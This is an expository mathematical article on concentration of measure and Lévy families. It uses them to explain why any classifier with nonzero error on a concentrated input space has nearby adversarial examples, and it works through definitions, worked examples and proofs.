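# Lévy families and the limits of robust classification on concentrated input spaces

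## Background: inputs, distances, errors and adversarial risk

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly. In the standard case, a change to a photograph's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice turns a correct label into an absurd one. Christian Szegedy and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but others have broken most of them, often quickly. These failures raise the question of whether a robust classifier exists for a given kind of input.

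In some input spaces, any set that holds a fixed share of the probability, even 1%, lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. A Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, usually of growing dimension, in which this effect becomes ever stronger. If the inputs that a classifier gets wrong hold a fixed share of the probability in a concentrated space, almost every input is close to a misclassified one, regardless of the classifier or how it was trained. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) gave a short proof of the general result in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. It is much harder to establish whether the result applies to photographs, text or other data that people want to classify, and the answer depends partly on definitions.

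### Ten points on a line

A metric probability space consists of a set of inputs, a distance between any two of them, and a probability distribution μ, which gives the probability that an input falls in any given subset. The distance must be symmetric, be zero only between an input and itself, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The proof uses the triangle inequality to show that an adversary who moves an input by b₁ and then by b₂ has moved it by at most b₁ + b₂. For images, the usual choices are Euclidean distance over all the pixel values, or the largest change to any single pixel, written ℓ∞. For strings of bits, the usual choice is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ.

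A simple example has ten inputs at positions 1 to 10 on a line. The distance between two inputs is the difference between their positions, and each input has probability 1/10. A classifier is any function f that assigns a label to every input, and the true labelling c is the function that assigns the right one. In this example, c labels positions 1 to 5 "low" and 6 to 10 "high", while f labels 1 to 7 "low" and 8 to 10 "high". The functions differ at 6 and 7, so the error region is E = {6, 7}. Its probability, μ(E) = 0.2, is the ordinary error ε.

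Suppose an adversary can move an input by at most a budget b before it reaches the classifier. The b-expansion of E, written E_b, is the set of all points within distance b of E. The adversary can turn an input into a misclassified one exactly when the input lies in E_b, so the adversarial risk is μ(E_b). With b = 1, the expansion is {5, 6, 7, 8} and the risk is 0.4. The risk rises to 0.6 at b = 2, 0.8 at b = 3, 0.9 at b = 4 and 1 at b = 5. The remaining share of inputs, γ = 1 − μ(E_b), is 0.4 at b = 2.

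Adversarial risk depends heavily on where the errors are. If f had been wrong at 9 and 10 instead, the ordinary error would still be 0.2, but an adversary with a budget of 2 could reach an error only from positions 7 to 10, so the risk would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. No other set of two or more points gives a lower risk. A limit that holds for every classifier must be based on the defender's best case, which is the error region that grows least when expanded.

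An input counts toward adversarial risk whenever a misclassified point lies within distance b of it, even if no practical algorithm could find that point. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the adversary in this definition has full knowledge of f, c and μ and unlimited computation.

Some authors instead measure the average distance from a random input to E and call it the classifier's robustness. In the example it is 2.1, which equals the sum of the shares of inputs outside E_b at successive budgets b, 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1. On a continuous space, the sum becomes the integral of 1 − μ(E_b) over all b. A bound on adversarial risk at every budget therefore also bounds the average distance.

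In continuous spaces, the set of points from which an adversary can reach a set by moving at most b may differ from the set of points at distance at most b from it. This is because the distance to a set is the greatest lower bound of the distances to its members, and no member need attain that bound. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, give the example of the interval (0, 1], which excludes 0. The adversary can reach it from any point in (−b, 1 + b], but the set of points at distance at most b from it is [−b, 1 + b]. On some spaces, the set of points from which the adversary can reach E may not even have a well-defined probability. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody use the "distance at most b" version and assume that the probabilities exist. The choice of version matters little, because an adversary with any budget slightly above b can reach a set from every point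 at distance at most b from it.

### What counts as a successful attack

Authors agree that a successful attack changes an input x into a nearby x′ on which f gives an unwanted label, but they disagree about what to compare that label with. Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature into three definitions according to this comparison. On the ten points with b = 1, each definition gives a different risk.

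| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Inputs at risk | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the altered input is misclassified | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.4 |
| Corrupted input | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the label is wrong for the original input | 6, 7, 8 | 0.3 |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the classifier's label has changed | 7, 8 | 0.2 |

When an input at position 5 is moved to 6, f still predicts "low". The prediction-change and corrupted-input definitions record no attack, because the prediction has not changed and it matches the true label of 5. The third definition records one, because the true label of 6 is "high" and f is wrong there. For an input that starts at 6, the first two definitions disagree. The corrupted-input definition counts it because f is already wrong there. The prediction-change definition does not, because f predicts "low" at 5, 6 and 7, so a budget of 1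 cannot change the prediction.

The same thing happens with real images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that it became a 5, but the classifiers they tested still labelled it 3. They also attacked a model proven to keep predicting the original, correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. When they used changes within that limit to turn digits into other digits, the model agreed with human labellers in 60% of cases if a program had made the changes, and in 12% if people had made them by hand. These error-region attacks did not violate the guarantee, which was against corrupted inputs.

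Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on a simple learning task with strings of 100 random bits, where the true label is "yes" only if every bit on a hidden list is 1. The learning algorithm starts with all 100 bits on its own list and removes any bit that is 0 in a "yes" example. If the hidden list has 20 bits, only about one random string in a million is a "yes", so the 7,232 training examples almost never include one and the algorithm removes nothing. Its ordinary error is still tiny. To change the prediction on a typical string, an adversary has to set all 100 bits to 1, which takes about 50 flips. To produce a misclassified string, the adversary only has to set the 20 hidden bits to 1, which takes about 10 flips. The classifier therefore looks about five times as robust under the definition based on changed predictions as under the one based on misclassification.

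The error-region and corrupted-input definitions coincide when no move within the budget changes the true label. In that case c(x′) = c(x), so f(x′) differs from one exactly when it differs from the other. If f also classifies the original input correctly, the prediction-change definition coincides with both. These assumptions are reasonable for imperceptible changes to photographs, but they may not hold at the budgets that a concentration theorem supplies.

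A perfect classifier shows the difference most starkly. If f = c there is no error region, and the error-region risk is zero at any budget. Under the other two definitions a perfect classifier of the ten points is still vulnerable at 5 and 6, where an honest step across the true boundary counts as an attack. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give an extreme case. Let the true label of a bit string be the parity of some chosen bits, that is, whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits flips the label, so with a budget of a single bit the true labelling has a corrupted-input risk of 1 against itself. (They call the corrupted-input definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball".)

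The general theorem uses the error region, as does everything below unless the text says otherwise. Gourdeau and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is harder to use in practice, because measuring error-region risk requires the true label of every altered input, whereas the corrupted-input version requires only the label already in the dataset. That is a good reason for experimenters to use the corrupted-input version as a stand-in. In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a prediction-change theorem for any classifier that does not give nearly all inputs the same label. This theorem does not depend on ordinary error, so it applies even to a perfect classifier.

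### From three inequalities to one property

Research on this subject began with particular input spaces. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a search along the inner sphere found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

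Their explanation rests on an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which set of a given size has the smallest boundary. In the plane this set is a disk, and on a sphere it is a cap. A set with a small boundary expands slowly, but when the dimension n is large, even a cap is close to most of the sphere. With ordinary error ε, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)/√n however the errors are arranged, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error of 1% in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.10.

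Two other results from 2018 had the same structure. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the prediction-change definition and studied Gaussian inputs, as well as data that a smooth function generates from them. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, if no label covers more than half the inputs, a move of length 2 can change the prediction on more than 80% of them, while a typical input has length close to √d. Diochnos and colleagues studied the Boolean cube, in which all strings of n bits are equally likely and distance is Hamming distance. Hamming balls are the sets that expand most slowly there. For strings of 10,000 bits, about 117 flips raise the risk from 1% to 50%, and about 234 raise it to 99%.

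Each of these proofs depends on knowing the slowest-expanding shape in its space, which is unknown for most spaces. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody saw that the argument can use an upper bound on the concentration function instead of the shape. This function measures how much probability can stay far from a set that holds half of it. Mathematicians have such bounds for many spaces, through differential geometry, eigenvalues and martingales (a tool from probability theory). The constants are worse on the sphere, the Gaussian and the cube, where the exact inequalities give tighter results. In the conference version, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) also mention concurrent work by Dohmatob and by Shafahi and colleagues, who had a tighter analysis for the sphere and the cube.

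*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still divides these inevitability results by definition, into prediction-change and error-region results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere theorem and discusses whether it explains the adversarial examples that people meet in practice. Its conclusion is "likely not by itself".

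### Notation

Two more functions describe the input space independently of any classifier. The general expansion function h(ε, b) is the smallest probability of a b-expansion among all sets of probability at least ε. The intrinsic robustness, 1 − h(ε, b), is the highest robustness that any classifier with ordinary error at least ε could achieve. The concentration function α(b) is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a set of probability at least one half, so α(b) = 1 − h(1/2, b).

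| Symbol | Meaning | Ten points, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = μ(E) | ordinary error | 0.2 |
| μ(E_b) | adversarial risk | 0.6 |
| γ | remaining share | 0.4 |
| h(ε, b) | least adversarial risk possible at error ε or more | 0.4 |
| 1 − h(ε, b) | intrinsic robustness | 0.6 |
| α(b) | concentration function | 0.3 |

Notation varies in the literature. Many papers on adversarial examples use ε for the budget, including those by Pydi and Jog and by Tramèr and colleagues. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also use ε for the budget, use α for the least ordinary error, and call h the "concentration function". Diochnos and colleagues use μ for the ordinary error and r for the budget. Gourdeau and colleagues use ρ for the budget, and Fawzi and colleagues use η for distance. In several of these papers, a plain h denotes the classifier.

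## The concentration function and Lévy families

In symbols, the concentration function is

α(b) = 1 − inf{μ(A_b) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2},

where A ranges over all sets that hold at least half the probability, and "inf" stands for the greatest lower bound. Michel Ledoux uses this definition in a 2001 monograph on concentration.

For the ten points on a line, the half that grows least when expanded is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and each unit of budget adds one point to it. So α(b) = (5 − b)/10, which falls in equal steps from 0.4 at b = 1 to 0 at b = 5.

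The function falls much faster on strings of random bits under Hamming distance. When the number of bits n is odd, the strings with more 0s than 1s make up exactly half of the space, and no other half expands more slowly. An adversary with b flips can reach this half from any string with at most (n − 1)/2 + b ones, so α(b) is the probability that n tosses of a fair coin give more than (n − 1)/2 + b heads. With 11 bits and 3 flips, the adversary cannot reach it from strings with 9, 10 or 11 ones, which are 67 of the 2,048, or 3.3%. If the 2,048 inputs were instead evenly spaced along a line, and the adversary could move them by 3/11 of its length, it could not reach the half at one end from 23% of them.

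### Functions that hardly vary

Concentration can also be stated in terms of functions. A real-valued function F on the inputs is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs. The number of 1s in a bit string is an example, because flipping one bit changes it by one. A median of F is a number m such that F ≤ m and F ≥ m each hold with probability at least 1/2. A space is concentrated exactly when every 1-Lipschitz function is close to its median on almost all inputs. Ledoux (1997), in *Concentration of Measure and Logarithmic Sobolev Inequalities*, proves both directions in a few lines.

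To go from sets to functions, let A be the set of inputs where F ≤ m. A has probability at least 1/2, so the inputs outside its expansion A_b have probability at most α(b). A 1-Lipschitz function rises by at most b over a distance of b, so F ≤ m + b everywhere in A_b. Therefore F exceeds m + b with probability at most α(b). The same argument for −F covers values below m − b, so F differs from m by more than b with probability at most 2α(b).

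To go from functions to sets, suppose that every 1-Lipschitz function exceeds each of its medians by more than b with probability at most β. Take any set A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2, and let F(x) be the distance from x to A. The triangle inequality makes F 1-Lipschitz. Since F is zero on A and never negative, 0 is a median. The inputs outside A_b are exactly those where F > b, so they have probability at most β. This holds for every such A, so α(b) ≤ β.

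*Intrinsic dimension of a dataset* defines the concentration function α in terms of 1-Lipschitz functions, which it treats as the "features" of the data. In a string of n random bits, the number of 1s rarely differs from n/2 by more than a few multiples of √n. Concentration extends this to every 1-Lipschitz function, including ones with no simple formula, such as the distance from a string to the nearest string that a given classifier gets wrong.

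Many theorems bound deviations from the mean instead of the median. Such theorems also bound α, up to a constant factor in b. If every 1-Lipschitz function exceeds its mean by b or more with probability at most β(b), then α(b) ≤ β(b/2). Ledoux proves this with the distance from x to A, capped at b. This function is zero on at least half the inputs, so its mean is at most b/2. Outside A_b it equals b, which is at least b/2 above the mean. For a bound of the form exp(−c·b²), replacing b with b/2 divides c by four.

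### Lévy families

A Lévy family is a sequence of metric probability spaces whose concentration functions α tend to zero at every fixed distance b > 0. Random bit strings of length n form a Lévy family if distance is the share of positions at which two strings differ, so that the largest distance is 1 for every n. At b = 0.1, α is 27% for 11 bits, 2.3% for 101 bits and about one in ten billion for 1,001 bits.

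The definition uses sets of probability one half, but any other fixed probability between 0 and 1 would work. Pestov gives an equivalent condition in *mm-Spaces and group actions*. If each space in the sequence contains a set A_n whose probability stays above some positive number independent of n, then for every b > 0 the probability of the b-expansion of A_n tends to 1. Classifiers call for this form because their error regions usually have probability far below one half.

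In a normal Lévy family, α_n(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·n·b²), with the same constants k1 and k2 for every n and b. Some authors add conditions. For example, *Metric and Mixing Sufficient Conditions for Concentration of Measure* defines normal Lévy families only for spaces of finite diameter, which excludes Gaussian distributions.

The terms "Lévy family" and "normal Lévy family" apply to sequences of spaces, not to single spaces. Photographs at one resolution form a single space, so the relevant quantity is the size of that space's concentration function. A limit gives no information about any particular member of a sequence, but a normal Lévy bound with explicit constants gives a numerical bound on the concentration function at each n. For a single space, *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) uses the term "normal concentration" for a bound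 of the form K·exp(−κb²).

For a space to be concentrated in a useful sense, α(b) must also be small when b is much less than the typical distance between two inputs. Pestov points out that α(b) tends to zero as b grows in every metric probability space, so it is not enough for α(b) to become small eventually.

### Normalization

Rescaling all distances doesn't change an attack if the budget is rescaled too, but it can change whether a sequence of spaces is a Lévy family. For example, a sequence that repeats the ten points on a line forever becomes a Lévy family if all distances in the n-th space are divided by n, because the diameter then tends to 0. A claim that some spaces form a Lévy family therefore needs a stated scale, usually one that keeps the diameter, or the typical distance between two random inputs, at about 1.

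Mahloujifar and colleagues note that this explains two apparently different results. In a normal Lévy family with typical distances of about 1, the adversary needs a budget of order 1/√n. If typical distances are about n, as they are for bit strings under Hamming distance, the same attack needs a budget of order √n. For Gaussian inputs under ordinary Euclidean distance, typical distances are of order √n and the budget does not depend on n. The table gives values for n = 10,000.

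| Inputs | Distance | Typical distance | Budget at which α(b) is 1% | Order of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | Number of differing bits | 5,000 | 117 | √n |
| Random bits | Share of differing bits | 0.5 | 0.0117 | 1/√n |
| Standard Gaussian | Euclidean | 141 | 2.33 | constant |
| Standard Gaussian | Euclidean, divided by √n | 1.41 | 0.0233 | 1/√n |

In every row the budget is about 2% of the typical distance. With a million coordinates instead of 10,000, it would be about 0.2%.

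The geometer Mikhail Gromov introduced a related measure, the observable diameter. Each 1-Lipschitz function has a shortest interval that contains its value with probability at least 1 − κ, where κ is some tiny number. The observable diameter is the greatest length of these intervals over all 1-Lipschitz functions. Ledoux's slides *The concentration of measure phenomenon* give its order as √n for bit strings under Hamming distance, constant for the Gaussian and 1/√n for the unit sphere. In a Lévy family it tends to zero, even if the ordinary diameter stays at 1. *Convergence of cones of metric measure spaces* (2024) states that a sequence of spaces is a Lévy family exactly when it converges, in Gromov's sense, to a one-point space.

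### Sequences that are not Lévy families

A sequence of spaces with more and more points need not form a Lévy family. Take n equally likely points in a circle, where the distance between two points is the number of steps around the circle, divided by the largest such number. The half that grows least is an arc. A budget of b extends the arc at both ends, adding a fraction b of all the points, so α(b) = 1/2 − b, apart from rounding. With a budget of 0.1, 40% of the points remain out of reach, however large n is. Bit strings differ because they can change in many independent directions, so even the half that grows least gains points along a very large boundary.

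A fixed interval fails to give a Lévy family for the same reason. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], the half that grows least is [0, 1/2], so again α(b) = 1/2 − b. Sampling the interval more finely does not change this, nor does describing each point with 10,000 coordinates, as long as the points still lie on a straight segment. A cube of any fixed dimension also fails, since a sequence that repeats one space has the same concentration function throughout.

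High dimension is not sufficient either. Suppose half the inputs lie in one cluster and half in another, at distance D. Each cluster has probability 1/2, and expanding it adds no probability until the budget b reaches D. So α(b) = 1/2 for every b < D, even if each cluster is a high-dimensional sphere that is very concentrated on its own. If the larger cluster holds 90% of the probability, α(b) is still at least 10% for every b < D. Data whose classes are far apart can have this structure.

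### Gaussian-type and exponential decay

In a normal Lévy family, α falls like exp(−c·n·b²), which is Gaussian-type decay. In some other spaces, α falls only exponentially, like exp(−c·b). The difference matters most when the remaining share γ is very small. To reduce a bound on γ from 1% to one in a million, the adversary needs about 1.7 times the budget under Gaussian-type decay and 3 times the budget under exponential decay, ignoring the constant in front of the exponential.

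The type of decay follows from inequalities that compare the overall variation of a function f with its local slope |∇f|. A Poincaré inequality, also called a spectral gap, is

Var(f) ≤ C·E|∇f|²,

where E denotes the average over μ and Var the variance. A logarithmic Sobolev inequality is stronger:

Ent(f²) ≤ 2C·E|∇f|², where Ent(g) = E[g log g] − E[g]·log E[g].

In both cases the same constant C must work for every smooth f.

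Ira Herbst found a way to derive Gaussian-type decay from the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which Ledoux reconstructs. Let F be a 1-Lipschitz function with mean zero, and let H(λ) = E[exp(λF)]. The function f = exp(λF/2) satisfies E|∇f|² ≤ (λ²/4)·H(λ), because the slope of F is at most 1. With this f, the logarithmic Sobolev inequality becomes

λH′(λ) − H(λ)·log H(λ) ≤ (Cλ²/2)·H(λ).

Dividing by λ²H(λ) shows that the derivative of (log H(λ))/λ is at most C/2. As λ tends to zero, this quotient tends to the mean of F, which is zero, so H(λ) ≤ exp(Cλ²/2) for every λ > 0. By Markov's inequality, the probability that F ≥ b is at most exp(−λb + Cλ²/2). This bound is smallest at λ = b/C, where it equals exp(−b²/(2C)).

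With the same f, the Poincaré inequality becomes H(λ) − H(λ/2)² ≤ (Cλ²/4)·H(λ). Applying this repeatedly, halving λ each time, bounds H(λ), but only for λ below 2/√C. Since λ can no longer grow in proportion to b, Markov's inequality gives a bound proportional to exp(−λb) with λ fixed, which decays exponentially in b.

For some distributions no better bound is possible. The exponential distribution, with density exp(−x) for x ≥ 0, satisfies a Poincaré inequality. The interval [0, log 2] has probability 1/2, and its b-expansion leaves out probability exactly exp(−b)/2. The distribution cannot satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, because Herbst's argument would then give it a much thinner tail. A distribution on two separated clusters satisfies neither inequality. A function equal to 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other has positive variance but zero slope on both, so no constant C works.

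These inequalities are useful in high dimensions because they carry over from one coordinate to any number of independent coordinates with the same C. Ledoux notes that concentration bounds usually do not. If each of n independent coordinates satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, and distance is Euclidean distance divided by √n, the result is a normal Lévy family. If the coordinates satisfy only a Poincaré inequality, the bound has the form exp(−c·√n·b). This still tends to zero at every fixed b, so the spaces form a Lévy family, but it may not be normal, as is the case for exponentially distributed coordinates.

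A transport inequality also leads to Gaussian-type decay, without any use of slopes. Let W(ν, μ) be the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn the distribution μ into ν, and let D(ν‖μ) be the relative entropy of ν with respect to μ. The inequality is W(ν, μ) ≤ √(2C·D(ν‖μ)) for every ν. Katalin Marton used inequalities of this kind to prove concentration as follows. Let A have probability at least 1/2, and let B be the set of inputs outside A_b. Restricting μ to A gives a distribution with relative entropy log(1/μ(A)), which is at most log 2, and restricting it to B gives one with relative entropy log(1/μ(B)). Carrying probability from A to B covers a distance of at least b, so

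b ≤ √(2C·log 2) + √(2C·log(1/μ(B))).

Once b exceeds the first term, solving for μ(B) gives a bound that falls like exp(−b²/2C), apart from a shift in b. Ledoux observes that this method seems well suited to inputs with dependent coordinates, such as neighbouring pixels.

### Concentration and isoperimetry

An isoperimetric theorem identifies the sets that expand least. For the standard Gaussian, these are half-spaces, the parts of the space on one side of a flat boundary. If a set has probability Φ(a), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, its b-expansion has probability at least Φ(a + b), with equality for half-spaces. Setting a = 0 gives α(b) = 1 − Φ(b) in every dimension. The theorem also applies to sets of every other size, which α does not cover directly.

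Such complete answers are rare. Yu (2025), in *Large Deviations Principle for Isoperimetry and Its Equivalence to Nonlinear Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, describes the problem as largely unresolved except in a few cases, such as the Gaussian, spheres and log-concave distributions on a line.

One can bound α without identifying the worst set, but the bound can be loose, as the Gaussian case shows. The Gaussian satisfies the logarithmic Sobolev inequality with C = 1, so Herbst's argument bounds deviations from the mean by exp(−b²/2). Converting from means to sets gives α(b) ≤ exp(−b²/8). This bound falls to 1% at an adversarial budget of 6.1, whereas the exact formula gives 2.3. Neither number depends on the dimension, so the easier method gets the dependence on dimension right but overstates the budget by a factor of about 2.6.

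### From Lévy to Talagrand

In his slides, Ledoux traces the idea to Émile Borel, who observed in 1914 that almost all the volume of a cube of high dimension n lies close, relative to √n, to the flat slice through the centre perpendicular to a main diagonal. This is the law of large numbers in geometric form, for a single function, the average of the coordinates. Paul Lévy proved a result for all functions with small oscillations on a high-dimensional sphere. Ledoux dates this result to 1919, while Mahloujifar and colleagues cite Lévy's 1951 book *Problèmes concrets d'analyse fonctionnelle*. Lévy's proof relied on the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere and, according to Pestov, became rigorous only with much later work by Gromov.

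Vitali Milman turned the result into a general method around 1970, with a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem. The theorem states that every n-dimensional convex body symmetric about its centre has a nearly ellipsoidal slice through that centre, with dimension at least proportional to log n. Milman chose the slice at random. The norm that has the body as its unit ball is a Lipschitz function on the sphere, so it is almost constant in most directions. This makes a random slice likely to be nearly round.

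Later work extended concentration results to other spaces. Christer Borell, and independently Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, proved the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in 1974, and Bernard Maurey used martingales to prove concentration for random permutations in 1979. Mahloujifar and colleagues credit Dan Amir and Milman (1980) with the result for random bit strings. Gromov and Milman (1983) set up a general framework for spaces with a distance and a probability measure. Pestov counts their paper, Lévy's book and Milman's proof as the three publications that shaped the theory.

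For inputs with many independent coordinates, Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, considered three main ways to define when a point is close to a set. One of them gives each coordinate a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and defines distance as the smallest total weight of the coordinates that an adversary must change to reach the set. For any fixed choice of weights, at most exp(−b²/2) of the probability lies at distance b or more from a set of probability one half. Talagrand also proved a weaker bound of 2·exp(−b²/4) that holds even when the weights are chosen separately for each input to maximize its distance from the set.

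Therefore, a convex function of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance rarely exceeds its median by more than a small constant, whatever n is. The distance to an error region is convex only if the region is essentially convex. Error regions seldom are, and for those that are not, the constant bound can fail. The Euclidean distance between two bit strings is the square root of the number of differing bits, so the 117 flips for strings of 10,000 bits correspond to a Euclidean distance of 10.8. This Euclidean budget grows like the fourth root of n.

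## How a small error region comes close to almost every input

The concentration function α covers only sets that hold at least half the probability, but the error region of a useful classifier is much smaller. Mahloujifar and colleagues get around this by expanding the region twice, first until it covers about half the inputs and then until it covers almost all of them. Their theorem applies to any classifier with error region E and ordinary error ε = μ(E):

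- If α(b₁) < ε, the adversarial risk at budget b₁ is more than 1/2.
- If also α(b₂) ≤ γ, the adversarial risk at budget b₁ + b₂ is at least 1 − γ.

### The two expansions

To prove the first part, suppose it is false, so that the b₁-expansion of E has probability at most 1/2. Let S be the set of inputs outside this expansion.

1. S has probability at least 1/2. By the definition of α, the b₁-expansion of S has probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − ε.
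2. E has probability ε. The probabilities of E and the b₁-expansion of S therefore add up to more than 1, so these two sets have some input x in common.
3. Since x is in the b₁-expansion of S, some y in S is within distance b₁ of x.
4. Since x is in E, this y is within distance b₁ of E. But S contains only inputs farther than b₁ from E, which is a contradiction.

The proof expands S instead of E because α does not directly bound how a set of probability 1% grows. A set with half the probability comes within b₁ of all but a share α(b₁) of the inputs, and E has too much probability to lie entirely within that remaining share.

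The b₁-expansion of E now holds at least half the probability, so at most α(b₂) ≤ γ of the probability lies farther than b₂ from the expansion. By the triangle inequality, every input within b₂ of the expansion is within b₁ + b₂ of E.

Step 3 has a small gap, because x can be at distance exactly b₁ from S even when no member of S is within b₁ of it. Suppose an input is 0 with probability 0.1, 0.5 with probability 0.4, and otherwise uniform on the interval from 1 to 1.5, excluding 1 itself. Then α(1) = 0, but the 1-expansion of E = {0} has probability only 1/2. The second part still holds, because it needs only "at least 1/2". To prove this, suppose the expansion had probability less than 1/2. Then for some small δ > 0, the inputs farther than b₁ + δ from E would still have probability at least 1/2, and the four steps work for them without the gap. Ledoux avoids the problem by defining expansions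 with distances strictly less than b.

On the ten points, the error region {9, 10} grows least, and ε = 0.2. Since α(4) = 0.1, the theorem applies with b₁ = 4, and the expansion {5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10} holds more than half the probability. For γ = 0.1 the theorem also requires b₂ = 4, which makes the total budget 8, only one more than the 7 the adversary needs to reach 90% of the points. The budget is nearly the length of the line because the line is not concentrated.

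For a standard Gaussian, the two steps give a tight bound on the budget. b₁ can be any number above Φ⁻¹(1 − ε), and b₂ can equal Φ⁻¹(1 − γ). If the error region is a half-space, an adversary needs a budget of exactly Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) + Φ⁻¹(1 − γ) to reach a risk of 1 − γ. So if the theorem overstates the budget for this space, the upper bound on α must be loose.

### Any bad event in place of an error

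The proof uses the classifier f and the true labelling c only to define the set E. The argument is therefore the same whether f is a neural network, a decision tree or a lookup table, and it doesn't depend on the training method, the amount of data or the number of classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise interprets the theorem for the sphere as a result about measure, not architecture.

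Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that E can be any set of undesirable inputs, such as those that three different classifiers all get wrong. If the probability of that set exceeds α(b₁), almost every input is close to a single input that fools all three. E could also be the set of messages that a spam filter lets through. Almost every message is then close to one that gets through, although altering a spam message in this way may make it harmless. A point of the space can also be a whole training set, as in their results on poisoning, where the bad event is that the learning algorithm produces a poor classifier from that set.

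The theorem is general, but it does not determine which wrong label the adversary obtains, and its proof by contradiction gives no method for finding the altered input. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats the existence of such inputs and their discovery as separate questions, since many inputs may be close to a failure that a particular attack cannot find efficiently.

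### Nearby errors that are themselves natural inputs

The support of μ consists of the inputs around which every ball has positive probability. Roughly, these are the inputs that can occur naturally. In all the spaces relevant here, the inputs outside the support have total probability zero. Removing them from E leaves its probability at ε, so the theorem also applies to the part of E inside the support. Almost every input is therefore close to a misclassified natural input, and the bound holds even if the adversary may submit only natural inputs. In the poisoning results, for example, the altered training sets contain only examples that could have occurred, all with correct labels.

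If the ordinary error is 1%, for example, we can cut E down further by discarding the half of the errors that look least typical and applying the theorem to the remaining 0.5%. The budget b₁ grows a little, because α(b₁) must now be below 0.5%, but almost every input is then close to one of the more typical errors.

For the same reason, the theorem does not cover errors off the data distribution. Suppose all natural inputs lie on a horizontal segment in the plane, and a classifier is right everywhere on the segment and wrong everywhere else. Its ordinary error is zero, so the theorem does not apply. But an adversary who is allowed to leave the segment can reach an error from any input with an arbitrarily small vertical move. Similarly, the altered photographs that fool a classifier may have nothing to do with concentration if they are images that no camera would produce.

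Huang's framework covers failures of this kind. For each point on a surface that carries the data, it measures the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, including changes that leave the surface. The probability that a data point needs a change of at most δ serves as the adversarial risk. This probability can be large even when no natural input lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

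### The least possible risk

The general expansion function h gives a sharper bound. The error region is one of the sets over which h(ε, b) is minimized, so the adversarial risk is at least h(ε, b), as Mahloujifar and colleagues state in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. The two-step theorem bounds h from below when only α is known.

The bound is the best possible if any set can be an error region. For any set A of probability at least ε, we can define a classifier that gives the true label outside A and a wrong label inside it. Its error region is exactly A, so its adversarial risk is μ(A_b). We can choose A to make this risk as close to h(ε, b) as we like, so the intrinsic robustness is exactly 1 − h(ε, b). *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives this construction in full.

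The construction uses the true labelling, which a learning algorithm does not have. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, caution that learning such a classifier may be much harder than proving that it exists. So 1 − h is an upper bound on robustness, and trained classifiers may fall far below it.

An example from Zhang and Evans shows that the most robust imperfect classifier can be an odd one, wrong only on inputs that are very easy to classify. The inputs come from two equally likely Gaussian clusters on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and an input's true label is the side it falls on. For small ε, the error region that grows least is a half-space at the outer end of one cluster, far from the boundary. If each cluster's centre is 3 standard deviations from the boundary and ε is 1%, perturbations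 of up to 2 standard deviations raise this classifier's risk to 24%. A more plausible classifier, with the same 1% of errors in a strip along the boundary, has a risk of 37%.

Zhang and Evans therefore minimize only over error regions in which the true label is sufficiently uncertain on average. The argument for equality still holds with this restriction, and the resulting ceiling is at most 1 − h. They and others have estimated both ceilings for image datasets.

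The two clusters also show why h can be much more informative than α. At a budget of 2, α is at least 42%, because expanding the set of inputs on one side of the boundary covers only a small part of the other cluster. The two-step theorem therefore gives no bound for an error of 1%, although every classifier with that error has a risk of at least 24%.

### The average distance to an error

Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the average-distance integral to cover an adversary who wants to raise the risk only to a target ρ. This adversary attacks the inputs nearest to E and leaves the others alone. The ρ-error robustness is the smallest average distance that achieves the target, taken over all inputs, with those left alone counted as zero.

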